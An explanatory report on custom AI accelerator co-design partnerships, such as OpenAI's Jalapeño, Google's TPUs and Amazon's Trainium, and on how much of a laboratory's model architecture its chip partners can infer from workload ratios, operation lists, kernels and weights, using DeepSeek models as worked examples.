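# Custom AI chip co-design partnerships as channels for model architecture knowledge

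## What is a chip co-design partnership, and who takes part in one?

In a chip co-design partnership, an AI laboratory and a chip company develop a processor together with the software or models that will run on it, so that each side can adjust its part to suit the other's. The processors are accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, its GPUs, as a general product. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium, and rent them out through their clouds. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a custom chip, meaning an accelerator for one company's own use. OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

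To design a chip that suits a model well, designers need to know something about that model and the ones planned after it. The AI laboratory therefore shares technical knowledge along with its requirements, sometimes with a company that builds rival models, such as Google or Amazon.

### What an accelerator does

An accelerator mostly multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, because that is most of what a neural network computes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's first training chip, TPU v2, from 2017. It had a 128-by-128 grid of multipliers and adders that performed 32,768 operations per clock cycle. It also had a small, fast memory on the chip, a larger memory beside the chip (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) and links to other chips. Google's 2025 chip, Ironwood, has the same parts in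 larger amounts, with 192 gibibytes of HBM compared with 16 for TPU v2, and groups of up to 9,216 chips compared with 256.

An AI chip can use far more energy fetching a number than multiplying it. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, estimated in a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space that one multiplication takes less than a picojoule, while fetching a number from the far side of the same chip takes roughly a thousand picojoules. Operators therefore process many users' requests in one batch, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it hundreds of times. A survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), identifies memory and software, rather than arithmetic capacity, as the limits on running these models. The hard decisions in chip design are therefore how much memory to include, how fast it should be and how to connect the chips, and the right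 answers depend on the model.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes it in two steps. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each comparing the tokens in its own way using a shorter version of the list. Then a small network processes each token separately.

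A mixture of experts changes the second step. The layer has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The chip therefore needs more memory relative to compute, because all the experts take up memory but only a few use the multipliers for any given token. When the experts sit on different chips, the tokens also have to travel between them.

A model's architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or the training recipe, which is the data, schedules, optimiser settings and reinforcement-learning methods used to produce the weights. Someone who knows only the architecture could build an untrained model of the same shape. To make it behave like the original, they would need the weights, or both a good recipe and a great deal of computing power.

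Two more terms matter because they translate directly into hardware. A model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it has to consult all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the system stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This store is the KV cache. Its size is easy to work out for an invented model with 60 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, if the key and the value are each as long as the hidden dimension and each number takes two bytes:

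2 lists × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes × 60 layers ≈ 1 megabyte per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 98 gigabytes. Many real models shrink the keys and values to save memory, so they often need much less. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI divides running a model into two phases along these lines. Prefill, which processes the prompt, mostly needs arithmetic, while decode, which writes the answer token by token, mostly needs fast memory.

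The other term is number format, which is how many bits each number gets and how the chip divides them up. Google's BF16 format, which arrived with TPU v2, spends eight of its sixteen bits on the exponent, which sets the range of sizes a number can have, and only seven on the fraction, which sets its precision. Google had determined that neural networks need range more than precision. Fewer bits mean more speed and less memory. Jouppi and colleagues put Ironwood's peak rate at 2,307 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 4,614 trillion in an eight-bit format. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) that a model with a trillion weights takes up about half a terabyte at four bits each. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM, so the weights alone would fill more than two of the chips at four bits and more than four at eight. But a format speeds up a model only on a chip that has circuits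 for it, and someone has to choose those circuits years ahead.

### From requirements to racks

A chip project starts with requirements. The company that will own the chip decides which workloads it must run and what it should optimise. A workload is the computation a model places on a chip, meaning the operations, their sizes, their order and how often they run. OpenAI chose to optimise output per watt because electricity for data centres limits it more than money does, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos are analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis whom OpenAI invited into its labs.

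Architects then decide the chip's architecture, including how many multipliers it has, how much memory of each kind, and what network it uses. They can't yet measure the chip at this stage. *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for Google's TPU architects, describes a proposed chip as observable only through simulation and analytical models. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator comes within 5% of measured hardware, but that figure is for a chip OpenAI now has. Ron Diamant, lead architect at Annapurna Labs, the chip company Amazon bought in 2015, told Amazon's news site that his team designs the full system first and works backwards to the chip.

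In the next stage, implementation, engineers turn the architecture into circuits and then into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can make. A laboratory usually hires an implementation partner, such as Broadcom or Marvell, which brings tested design blocks and experience with the factories. Marvell says on a page promoting this service that the most advanced custom AI chips have about 100 billion transistors spread over several pieces of silicon. Marvell's engineers have to check the timing between the pieces, the power supply, the heat and the mechanical stress.

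Tape-out is the point at which the finished design goes to a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures chips for others. Any later change to the design requires manufacturing a new version. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had a second version of Jalapeño in manufacture by August 2026, with roughly 25% better performance per watt than the first.

A hardware manufacturer then mounts the chips on boards and the boards in racks. The scale-up network, the fast links that let a group of chips work almost as one, runs within and between the racks. Company statements and the trade press make the division of labour for Jalapeño fairly clear. Broadcom does the implementation and networking, Celestica builds the racks, and TSMC reportedly makes the silicon, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

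Software is developed alongside the hardware. The chip's owner supplies the basic tools, but someone must also write kernels, programs that each carry out one model operation on a particular chip. Shan and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's kernels run to about 3,000 lines. Amazon's engineers write software while the chip is still being designed, and use the software and the design to test each other. OpenAI says that every new model family needs new kernels, even after the chip ships. A chip team that helps with them can therefore learn about a model long after the hardware design is final.

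### Why the designers need to know about plans

Jouppi and colleagues say it takes two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator. HotHardware gives the same figure for concept to tape-out alone. Lin and Hsiao, in *Google DeepMind pushes for faster ASIC design, energy efficiency*, report that Dean has spoken of two years or more, and that Google hopes AI tools will cut this to between six and nine months. Machine-learning methods often change within weeks or months, according to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), so the models a chip's designers started with are out of date by the time it arrives.

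Dean said in the Latent Space interview that a chip begun today may take two years to reach a data centre and should then stay useful for three to five more, so its designers have to guess what computations people will want two to six years out. Google therefore keeps its chip architects in constant contact with its modelling researchers. Small changes can sometimes still get into the next TPU, but bigger ones wait for what Dean called "TPU N plus two", where N is the current chip. The team may include a speculative feature if it takes up little chip area, accepting the waste if the idea fails, but larger features need a lot of experiments first. Google also adapts its models to the chips it will have, and may train a model in a low-precision format that only the next generation of chips supports.

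OpenAI claims to have gone much faster. When it announced Jalapeño, OpenAI (2026) said the chip took nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring. Both figures could be right if OpenAI counted from around February 2025, with a team already in place, but its announcement gives no starting date.

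Neither figure is comparable with Google's, because both stop at tape-out. OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027. On OpenAI's schedule, the project will have taken about two and a half years from the middle of 2024 to first deployment, which is within Google's range, or a little under two years if counted from February 2025. A quick tape-out means designers don't have to forecast as far ahead, but they still have to forecast. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape, so its designers are presumably planning for models that nobody has trained yet.

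A chip team does not always need a detailed forecast of future models, because a flexible chip can run a kind of model that its designers had never seen. Google deployed TPU v2 in 2017, before it used the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in production. Transformers made up 21% of Google's production workload fifteen months after the transformer paper came out, and they make up 74% in 2026. Yet Jouppi and colleagues report that the TPU v2 block diagram still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Google even found a new use for the SparseCore, a unit it built for recommendation systems, in speeding up communication between chips. Jouppi and colleagues are Google engineers writing about Google's product, but the dates are hard to dispute.

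The TPU changed mostly in quantity between the generations, with ten times the memory, wider links, an eight-bit number format, and many more chips in a group. These quantities depend on how large the models will be and how people will run them. So the TPU probably shows that a chip team needs a fair idea of a future model's dimensions but not its detailed design.

### Who owns the chip, and who has to be told

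Google's chip architects and modelling researchers are colleagues, so no knowledge leaves the company through Dean's conversations. When a laboratory works with an outside firm, how knowledge travels depends on who owns the design.

Sometimes the laboratory designs the chip and a partner implements it, as with OpenAI and Broadcom. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design the accelerators and the systems around them, and that the two companies would develop and deploy up to 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. Axios reported that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. OpenAI says its roadmap of future models informed the chip. In principle, OpenAI can keep that roadmap among its own hardware staff and give Broadcom a design that reflects it.

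In other cases a cloud company owns the design and the laboratory advises. Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs Trainium, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is its most visible laboratory partner. Amazon names Anthropic as its partner in Project Rainier, a very large Trainium supercomputer, and Gadi Hutt, Annapurna's director of product and customer engineering, says the team works closely with customers to make sure it builds the right things. These statements are promotional and give no detail about what Anthropic tells the chip designers. The arrangement still matters because the chip designers who need the forecast work for Amazon, which also develops its own models.

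In the lightest arrangement, the laboratory only tunes its software for a chip that another company has already designed, as OpenAI does for Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI built its own kernel language, Gluon, which gives its programmers direct access to the GPU's low-level instructions. A laboratory with enough skilled engineers can do much of this work without telling the vendor anything about its models, but if it asks the vendor to help with a slow kernel, it has to show at least part of the workload.

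Companies can occupy more than one of these positions. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, according to a public filing that Mint reported on. Google Cloud lists Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney among the heavy users of its TPUs. OpenAI reportedly intends to buy Google's chips too, but the report relies on one unnamed source and the terms weren't final.

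Broadcom supplies Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with one another. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, cited Google's TPU as an example of the custom accelerators Broadcom makes for customers. He added that Apple and the start-up Safe Superintelligence also use TPUs, and that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPU racks from Broadcom in two consecutive quarters, according to Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*.

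This leaves open how much the work on a chip reveals to a laboratory's partners about its model architecture and plans, and how far engineering methods, contracts and staffing rules can limit what those partners learn or what they do with it.

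## What does a chip team need to know about a model?

Chip designers mostly need sizes and rates, such as how much memory a model and its users will take up, how many bytes the chips must fetch for each token, how few bits each number can use, how much data the chips will send one another, and how much text the model reads for every word it writes. A laboratory can give many of these as single numbers. Other parts of a chip depend on the order and timing of the model's operations, and to design those parts, the team needs to see something much closer to the model itself.

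DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that built it, publishes its models' weights and has explained how hardware shaped the design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which each token uses 37 billion. The model has 61 layers, and each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share.

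### Memory capacity

The model's weights have to fit in HBM. At eight bits each, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so they need at least four Jalapeño chips, which have 216 gigabytes each. Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025, *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, SemiAnalysis), so the same model would need five.

The KV cache has to fit as well. Zhao and colleagues put it at 70,272 bytes per token in BF16, which works out at 576 numbers in each layer. If the key and the value were each as long as the hidden dimension of roughly 7,000, the cache would be about 24 times larger. DeepSeek gets it this small by training the model to compress the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short list. For a long conversation:

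70,272 bytes × 128,000 tokens ≈ 9.0 gigabytes

Four Jalapeño chips have 864 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights leave 193 gigabytes free, enough for 21 such conversations if the chips needed no working space. Five Trainium3 chips would have room for only five conversations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has fewer weights than DeepSeek-V3, but Zhao and colleagues give its cache as 516,096 bytes per token, so the same conversation takes 66 gigabytes and only two would fit in 193 gigabytes. Because the number of weights doesn't determine how many conversations fit, the designers also need to know the cache size per token, the length of the conversations, and how many the laboratory expects to have open at once. The last two depend more on product plans than on the model.

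Chip companies have misjudged models' memory needs before. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recount that Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid HBM by filling very large chips with fast on-chip memory. This was plausible when the companies started a decade ago, but language models outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies later had to add external memory.

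### Memory bandwidth

To write one token, the chips have to fetch every weight that the token uses. With ordinary attention they also fetch the conversation's whole KV cache. For DeepSeek-V3 at eight bits, 128,000 tokens into a conversation:

37 gigabytes of weights + 9 gigabytes of KV cache = 46 gigabytes per token

Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood's HBM has a bandwidth of 7,300 gigabytes a second. Four Ironwood chips could therefore generate at most about 630 tokens a second for a single user, and only if the data were spread perfectly evenly across them.

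Arithmetic speed hardly matters in this case. Early in a conversation the cache is tiny, and fetching the 37 gigabytes of weights takes the four chips about 1.3 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the token requires about 74 billion operations, which the chips could do in about 4 microseconds at their peak eight-bit rate. Fetching takes roughly 300 times as long as computing. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling machine-learning systems, reports a similar result for a much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, on one GPU. In the simulation, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, and 10% more arithmetic capacity made no difference.

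Operators narrow this gap by batching, but that works less well for a mixture of experts. If 32 conversations each send a token to 8 of 256 experts at random, they reach about 163 different experts, and the chip uses each one it fetches only about 1.6 times on average. In a model without experts, it would use every weight 32 times. Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. For this, the designers mainly need to know the number of active weights per token, but they also need the number of experts and a realistic batch size.

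### Number formats

The designers also want to know how few bits per number a model can use without losing much accuracy, which the laboratory has to find out by experiment. Before using an eight-bit format for DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues tested it on two versions of an earlier model, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with the 16-bit format BF16.

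They got that result by adding up the products at higher precision and by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which DeepSeek was using, kept only 13 fraction bits in the running total and had to move data between different units on the chip to apply the scales. Zhao and colleagues asked for more precise totals and for hardware that applies the scales itself, and they note that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, applies the scales in hardware. A chip team could learn quite a lot from these requests about how DeepSeek trains its models, and would have found them useful several years earlier.

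DeepSeek also invented a logarithmically spaced number format for data travelling between chips. In tests on models of about 7 billion weights, it was more accurate than the usual eight-bit formats. But the GPUs had no circuits for it, and converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead to the transfer, so DeepSeek didn't use it.

Some parts of a model need more precise number formats than others. DeepSeek's 2026 models store most expert weights in four bits, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing the main KV cache in four bits too, but keeping a smaller cache of recent tokens in eight bits because it was more sensitive to low precision. Chip designers therefore need to know which format each part uses, and they have to decide which formats to build fast circuits for. Patel and colleagues report that Trainium3 handles four-bit numbers no faster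 than eight-bit ones. If that is right, running a four-bit model on Trainium3 saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

### The network between chips

Zhao and colleagues calculated how the traffic between experts on different chips limits DeepSeek-V3's speed. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles about 32 tokens at a time. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, it goes to nine experts, and each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

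32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes per layer

A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes about 121 microseconds per layer for this transfer. DeepSeek's serving system interleaves two batches, which doubles the time per layer, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds and the model can generate at most 67 tokens a second. With the 900-gigabyte-a-second links in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the limit rises to about 1,200. Zhao and colleagues stress that the higher figure is theoretical and they haven't tested it.

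DeepSeek also changed the model to suit its network. It trained on the H800, a GPU for which Nvidia had slowed the links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with regulations. Links between servers were slower still. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts into eight groups, put each group in one server, and restricted every token to experts in at most four servers. It removed the restriction in DeepSeek-V4. A chip team that studied only the earlier model might have assumed the four-server limit was a lasting feature of the workload rather than a workaround for a particular GPU.

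*DeepSeek-V4* also has a rule for how fast the links need to be. A token's visit to one expert costs 6 × h × d operations, where h is the hidden dimension and d is the expert's internal width, and it moves 3 × h bytes. Dividing one by the other removes h:

operations per byte = 2 × d = 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro can finish sending data while it computes if, at peak, it performs at most 6,144 operations for every byte its links can send. Making the links faster would then help little. Ironwood has six links of 100 gigabytes a second each and a peak of 4,614 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 7,700 operations per byte. Its links are slightly slow for this model by that rule, but the shortfall may not show up in practice because real workloads rarely reach peak arithmetic.

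The designers also need to know the size of the messages. Ma and Patterson point out that decoding in small batches produces small, frequent messages, for which delay matters more than bandwidth. The layout of the network also depends on the model. Trainium2's network is a torus, in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. Patel and colleagues say that with Trainium3 Amazon added a switched network, in which any chip can reach any other through a switch, because it performs better for mixture-of-experts models. They also say that most Trainium2 chips went into groups of 64 rather than 16 because the models that Anthropic serves need a larger scale-up network. They name no source for this, but if it is true, a fact about private models determined how Amazon built most of its Trainium2 systems.

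### Reading prompts and writing answers

Prefill and decode need different hardware, so the designers also have to know how much of each the chip will do. Ma and Patterson list what each recent trend in models demands of the hardware. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, need more memory and bandwidth, and so do long contexts. Diffusion, in which a model produces a whole output at once and then refines it in steps, is the only trend they list that mainly needs more arithmetic. A chip team would want to know if a laboratory was planning to move its main product to diffusion, because much of the expensive memory on the chip would be wasted.

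The balance also depends on what people use the models for. AI agents, which call tools and read the results, take in far more text than they write. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for this kind of use. All 40 of its layers process each token it writes, but prompt tokens mostly pass through only the first 20, and the later layers build most of their KV cache from the 20th layer's output. The model uses 16 billion weights per token when writing and 8 billion when reading. A chip team that assumed 16 billion for both would overestimate the arithmetic for prompts by about a factor of two.

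Some models also predict extra tokens in advance. DeepSeek-V3 has a small module that proposes an additional token, which the main model then checks. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these proposals are correct and that the module makes generation 1.8 times faster. Chip designers need to know about such methods because they change how many tokens the chip processes in each step.

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his team optimised the company's own chip, Jalapeño, for "serving patterns" as well as kernels, memory movement and networking. The patterns come from OpenAI's logs of how people use its products. A partner who saw these patterns would learn about OpenAI's customers as well as its models.

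### How quickly the answers change

The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shows how far the numbers can move between two models from one laboratory, in papers published 16 months apart.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 671 billion | 552 billion |
| Weights used per written token | 37 billion | 16 billion |
| Weight memory at eight bits | 671 GB | 552 GB |
| Fewest chips with 216 GB each | 4 | 3 |
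| KV cache per token | 70,272 bytes | 890 bytes |
| KV cache for 128,000 tokens | 9.0 GB | 0.11 GB |

The figures for V4.1-Flash leave out 196 billion weights in a lookup table, which can be stored in the host computer's ordinary memory. They also leave out the small cache of recent tokens, whose size doesn't grow with the conversation.

The KV cache per token shrank by a factor of 79. DeepSeek made each entry smaller, merged the entries of neighbouring tokens, let several layers share one cache, and stored the result in four bits. Each layer in the model's second half also selects 512 entries from the shared cache instead of reading all of it. A chip team that began work in May 2025 and planned for DeepSeek-V3's cache would have provided far more memory and bandwidth for long conversations than V4.1-Flash needs, and its plan would have been out of date well before the chip was ready.

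The weights didn't follow the same trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, both more than DeepSeek-V3. At eight bits per weight, it would need eight chips with 216 gigabytes of memory each. Extrapolating from published models would have misled the designers about the cache and helped them little with the weights, since the laboratory went on to build both a smaller and a much larger model. DeepSeek's researchers presumably knew which of these ideas looked promising long before the papers came out, and a laboratory is useful to a chip team because it has that kind of knowledge.

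### Google's workload tables

Google has published summaries of the workloads that its chip teams design for. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, an inference chip. According to later TPU papers, 61% of the workload in 2016 was multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that Google used for recommendations and advertising, but by 2019 and 2020 the workload was roughly balanced across network types.

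*TPU v4* (2023) reports that internal language models made up 31% of Google's workload in 2022. Google chose eight applications to represent its production workload and compared two generations of TPU on them. Most ran 1.5 to 2 times faster on the newer chip, but one recurrent network, an older design that reads text step by step, ran 3.3 times faster, which surprised Google's engineers. They left language models out of the comparison because nobody had optimised them for the older chip. Although Google designed both chips and all the models, it couldn't predict every speed-up from a summary of the workload, and it couldn't fairly measure language models, its largest new category, without good kernels.

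The newest paper of this kind is by Jouppi and colleagues, from 2026. Besides the 74% share for transformers, it reports that recurrent networks have under 0.5% and that diffusion models have overtaken the convolutional networks once common for images. These shares show Google's architects which kinds of model to care about, but designers of a memory system or interconnect would also need model sizes, which Google doesn't publish for its current models.

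Google has also been slow to describe hardware features that would hint at the workload. The SparseCore, its unit for recommendation models, was in TPU v2 in 2017, but Google didn't disclose it until the 2023 paper. Jouppi and colleagues don't explain the delay.

### Four levels of detail

A lab can describe its workload to a chip team at roughly four levels of detail, each revealing more about the model than the last.

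The least revealing information is a set of overall ratios of compute, memory and bandwidth. DeepSeek published one such ratio, 6,144 operations per byte, as advice to hardware vendors. A requirement derived from a model's size and target speed works in much the same way. *MLSYSIM* gives the example of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. To write a token every 50 milliseconds, the chip needs to read 2,800 gigabytes a second. Figures like these are enough to choose the amount of HBM, its speed, and the number and speed of the links. They do reveal a little about the model, since anyone who knows DeepSeek's formula can halve 6,144 and get the width of an expert.

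Next, the designers need a list of the model's operations, with the dimensions and number format of each and how often it runs. They use it to choose the shape of the matrix units, the size of the on-chip memory and the formats to support, and to decide whether to build dedicated circuits for an unusual operation. For instance, DeepSeek's selective attention repeatedly finds the 512 highest-scoring entries in a long list. Google's SparseCores can do this kind of selection, but they take up about 5% of the chip's area, and a team that had never heard of selective attention would have little reason to set aside area for it in language models.

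*DeepSeek-V4* gives another example. Between matrix multiplications, the model applies a function that involves exponentials, which can delay the matrix units. DeepSeek proposes replacing it with a function that needs less computation. A chip team could instead build faster units for the existing function, but it would have to know which function the laboratory intends to use.

Kernels and whole computation graphs show the order of operations and which ones must wait for others. DeepSeek wrote one large kernel for its expert layers that splits the experts into small waves, so the chip computes one wave while sending the data for the next. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong versions without the overlap. The kernel also revealed hardware needs that a list of operations wouldn't have. Because it keeps the arithmetic, memory and network busy at the same time, the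 chip can reach its power limit and slow down, so DeepSeek asked vendors for more power headroom. It also asked for faster signalling between chips, so that a chip could send data as soon as it was ready instead of waiting for another chip to fetch it.

Access to kernels also lets engineers find savings in the model itself. While working on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek found that one step in every block forced the chip to read the same data again. Its engineers changed the model so that each block uses mixing coefficients the previous block has already computed. This let them merge the steps into one kernel, and together the changes halved the memory traffic in that part of the model, with negligible loss of quality. A chip company's engineers could hardly have suggested this from a table of operations, without seeing that part of the architecture in full.

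Working code with weights gives away the most, because it is the model itself. It is also what chip designers need least, but two jobs depend on it. One is testing whether a low-precision format is accurate enough, which depends on the actual values in the network. DeepSeek could simplify the four-bit format for its KV cache because the largest value it saw in training was around 10 and the format could represent values up to 2,688. Its engineers needed the trained model to learn this, but a chip team would have needed only the two numbers. The other job is testing finished chips. OpenAI says engineering samples of Jalapeño have run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of its coding models, in the lab at the intended frequency and power. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether Broadcom's staff had access to the model during those tests. A laboratory can also do some of this testing with a substitute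 program that behaves enough like the real model.

| Design decision | Least detail that usually settles it |
|---|---|
| Amount and speed of HBM, number and speed of links | Overall ratios, with a target speed |
| Shape of the matrix units, on-chip memory, number formats, special units | Mix and sizes of operations |
| Power headroom, signalling between chips, overlap of computing and sending, compiler | Kernels and computation graphs |
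| Final check of accuracy at low precision, tests on finished chips | Running code with weights |

The table is approximate. A team building a very flexible chip could manage with less, and a team trying to get the last few per cent of efficiency would ask for more. The requirements also depend on what the chip is for. Jalapeño is for inference, so its designers don't need to know how OpenAI trains its models. Trainium and most TPUs also do training, so their designers need to know part of the training recipe. For example, DeepSeek trains with an optimiser called Muon, which needs the complete gradient matrix for each weight matrix and does many extra matrix multiplications that run safely in BF16. A team tuning a training chip for DeepSeek would learn about this choice but wouldn't need to see the training data.

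The designers need the ratios first, the kernels once the design is taking shape, and the weights mainly once there are chips to test. A lab that shares only ratios at the start may still reveal the most sensitive thing it has at that point, the direction of its research. For example, a rival who learned two years early that the lab was planning for ten times less KV cache per token would know from that one number that the lab expected to solve a problem others were still working on.

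## How much of a model's architecture can be worked out from that information?

A chip partner that knows only overall ratios can rule out many architectures, but several very different ones will still fit. If it also knows the sizes of the model's operations, it can work out nearly all the dimensions. With the kernels and the full computation graph, it has the architecture itself. It would still lack the weights, the training data and most of the training recipe, because a team can design a good chip without them.

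### Two models with the same KV cache

Suppose a laboratory tells its chip partner only that a planned model needs 327,680 bytes of KV cache per token. In an ordinary transformer, that figure comes from multiplying five numbers:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The key-value heads are the attention heads that store keys and values of their own, and the head size is the length of each list they store. With a head size of 128 and two bytes per number, two quite different models give the same result:

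2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 × 2 = 327,680

2 × 40 layers × 16 heads × 128 × 2 = 327,680

Both depths are realistic. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, lists 80 layers for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 40 for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights. Seven different depths between 20 and 160 layers give a whole number of heads, even without changing the head size or number format.

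The total number of weights doesn't determine the architecture either. The weights in an ordinary layer grow roughly with the square of the hidden dimension, so a 40-layer model has about as many weights as an 80-layer model if its hidden dimension is 1.4 times as large. The chips would also take about as long to fetch either model's weights, so a target speed doesn't distinguish the two. Both need nearly the same HBM, so a chip team can size the memory without knowing which one the laboratory will build.

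An exact figure can reveal more than a rounded one, though. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70,272 bytes per token, and the prime factors of that number are 2s, 3s and a single 61. Because 61 would be an unusual choice for anything else in a model, a reader could reasonably guess that it is the number of layers, which is correct. "About 70 kilobytes" would not provide that clue. The exact figure in the invented example, 327,680 bytes, is less revealing because its prime factors are only 2s and a 5, which could come from almost any part of a model.

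### How one kernel settles it

An attention kernel works on arrays of particular sizes, and programmers often write those sizes into the code to make it fast. The array of keys has four dimensions: the conversations in the batch, the key-value heads, the tokens so far and the head size. If the partner sees 8 heads and a head size of 128, it can divide:

327,680 ÷ (2 × 8 × 128 × 2) = 80 layers

The 40-layer model drops out, even though nobody told the partner how many layers there were. One kernel and one ratio were enough.

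Real kernels are a little harder to read. Laboratories split a large model's arrays across chips, so a kernel may show only one chip's share. Two heads on a chip could mean 8 heads spread over 4 chips or 16 spread over 8, so the partner would also need to know the number of chips. A company that designs the racks probably knows that. The division also assumes that every layer stores the same amount, but in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash several layers share a cache.

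A partner with a list of operations can read the hidden dimension, the number of heads, and the number and width of the experts directly from it, and can work out the number of layers from how many times each operation runs. The list doesn't show how the operations are connected. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it would show 40 attention layers but not the shortcut that lets prompts mostly skip the last 20.

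The missing connections matter more when the model is unusual. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both have 80 layers and 64 attention heads, and the inner widths of their feed-forward networks differ by only 3%. An engineer who saw such sizes could probably guess the rest correctly from common practice. If the laboratory had invented a new way to connect the layers, the engineer would guess wrong, and the new connection may be what a rival would most like to learn.

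The computation graph shows how a model's operations connect, so a complete graph with its sizes fully specifies the architecture. Most partners would presumably see only part of the graph, such as the few kernels that run too slowly. They would know those parts precisely and have to infer the rest. They might not know whether the design was the next product or one of many experiments, although a laboratory that asks for help making a kernel faster probably intends to use that kernel.

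A chip partner that receives working code and the weights has the finished model. It doesn't get the training data itself, but models memorise parts of that data. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of how AI hardware leaks information, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) say this happens especially when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small dataset.

### What stays hidden

Ratios, lists of operations and kernels all describe how much work the chip has to do, and that depends on the sizes of the arrays and hardly at all on the numbers in them. Multiplying two matrices takes the same time whatever they contain. A partner that has everything short of the running model therefore still lacks:

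- the weights, since a kernel shows how large each matrix is but not its contents
- the training data, including where the laboratory got it, how it filtered it and how it mixed the sources
- the learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and most of the other settings of the training run
- the tasks and grading methods for reinforcement learning
- the experiments behind the design, including the ones that failed.

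Chips that save time by skipping multiplications by zero are an exception, because their speed depends on the values being multiplied. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used this timing to predict a network's outputs.

A chip partner that knew only a model's layer count, number of attention heads and inner width couldn't tell whether it was designing for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, both open models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* lists both with 64 layers, 40 attention heads and an inner width of 27,648, but they were trained separately and have different weights.

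### What a training workload adds

A company that helps design a training chip also learns some of the training recipe. It needs to know the batch size (how much text the laboratory processes before each update to the weights), which affects how much memory the chips need and how often they exchange results. It also needs to know how the laboratory divides the model among the chips, and it may learn which optimiser the laboratory uses, such as Muon, which DeepSeek uses.

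The number format can be the most useful of these facts. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. Patel and colleagues report, without naming the laboratories or a source, that some Western laboratories already use four-bit numbers in the forward pass and more precise ones in the backward pass, with little noticeable loss of quality. A chip team that learned this from a customer would know that a cheaper way of training works on a large model, which others might need expensive experiments to find out.

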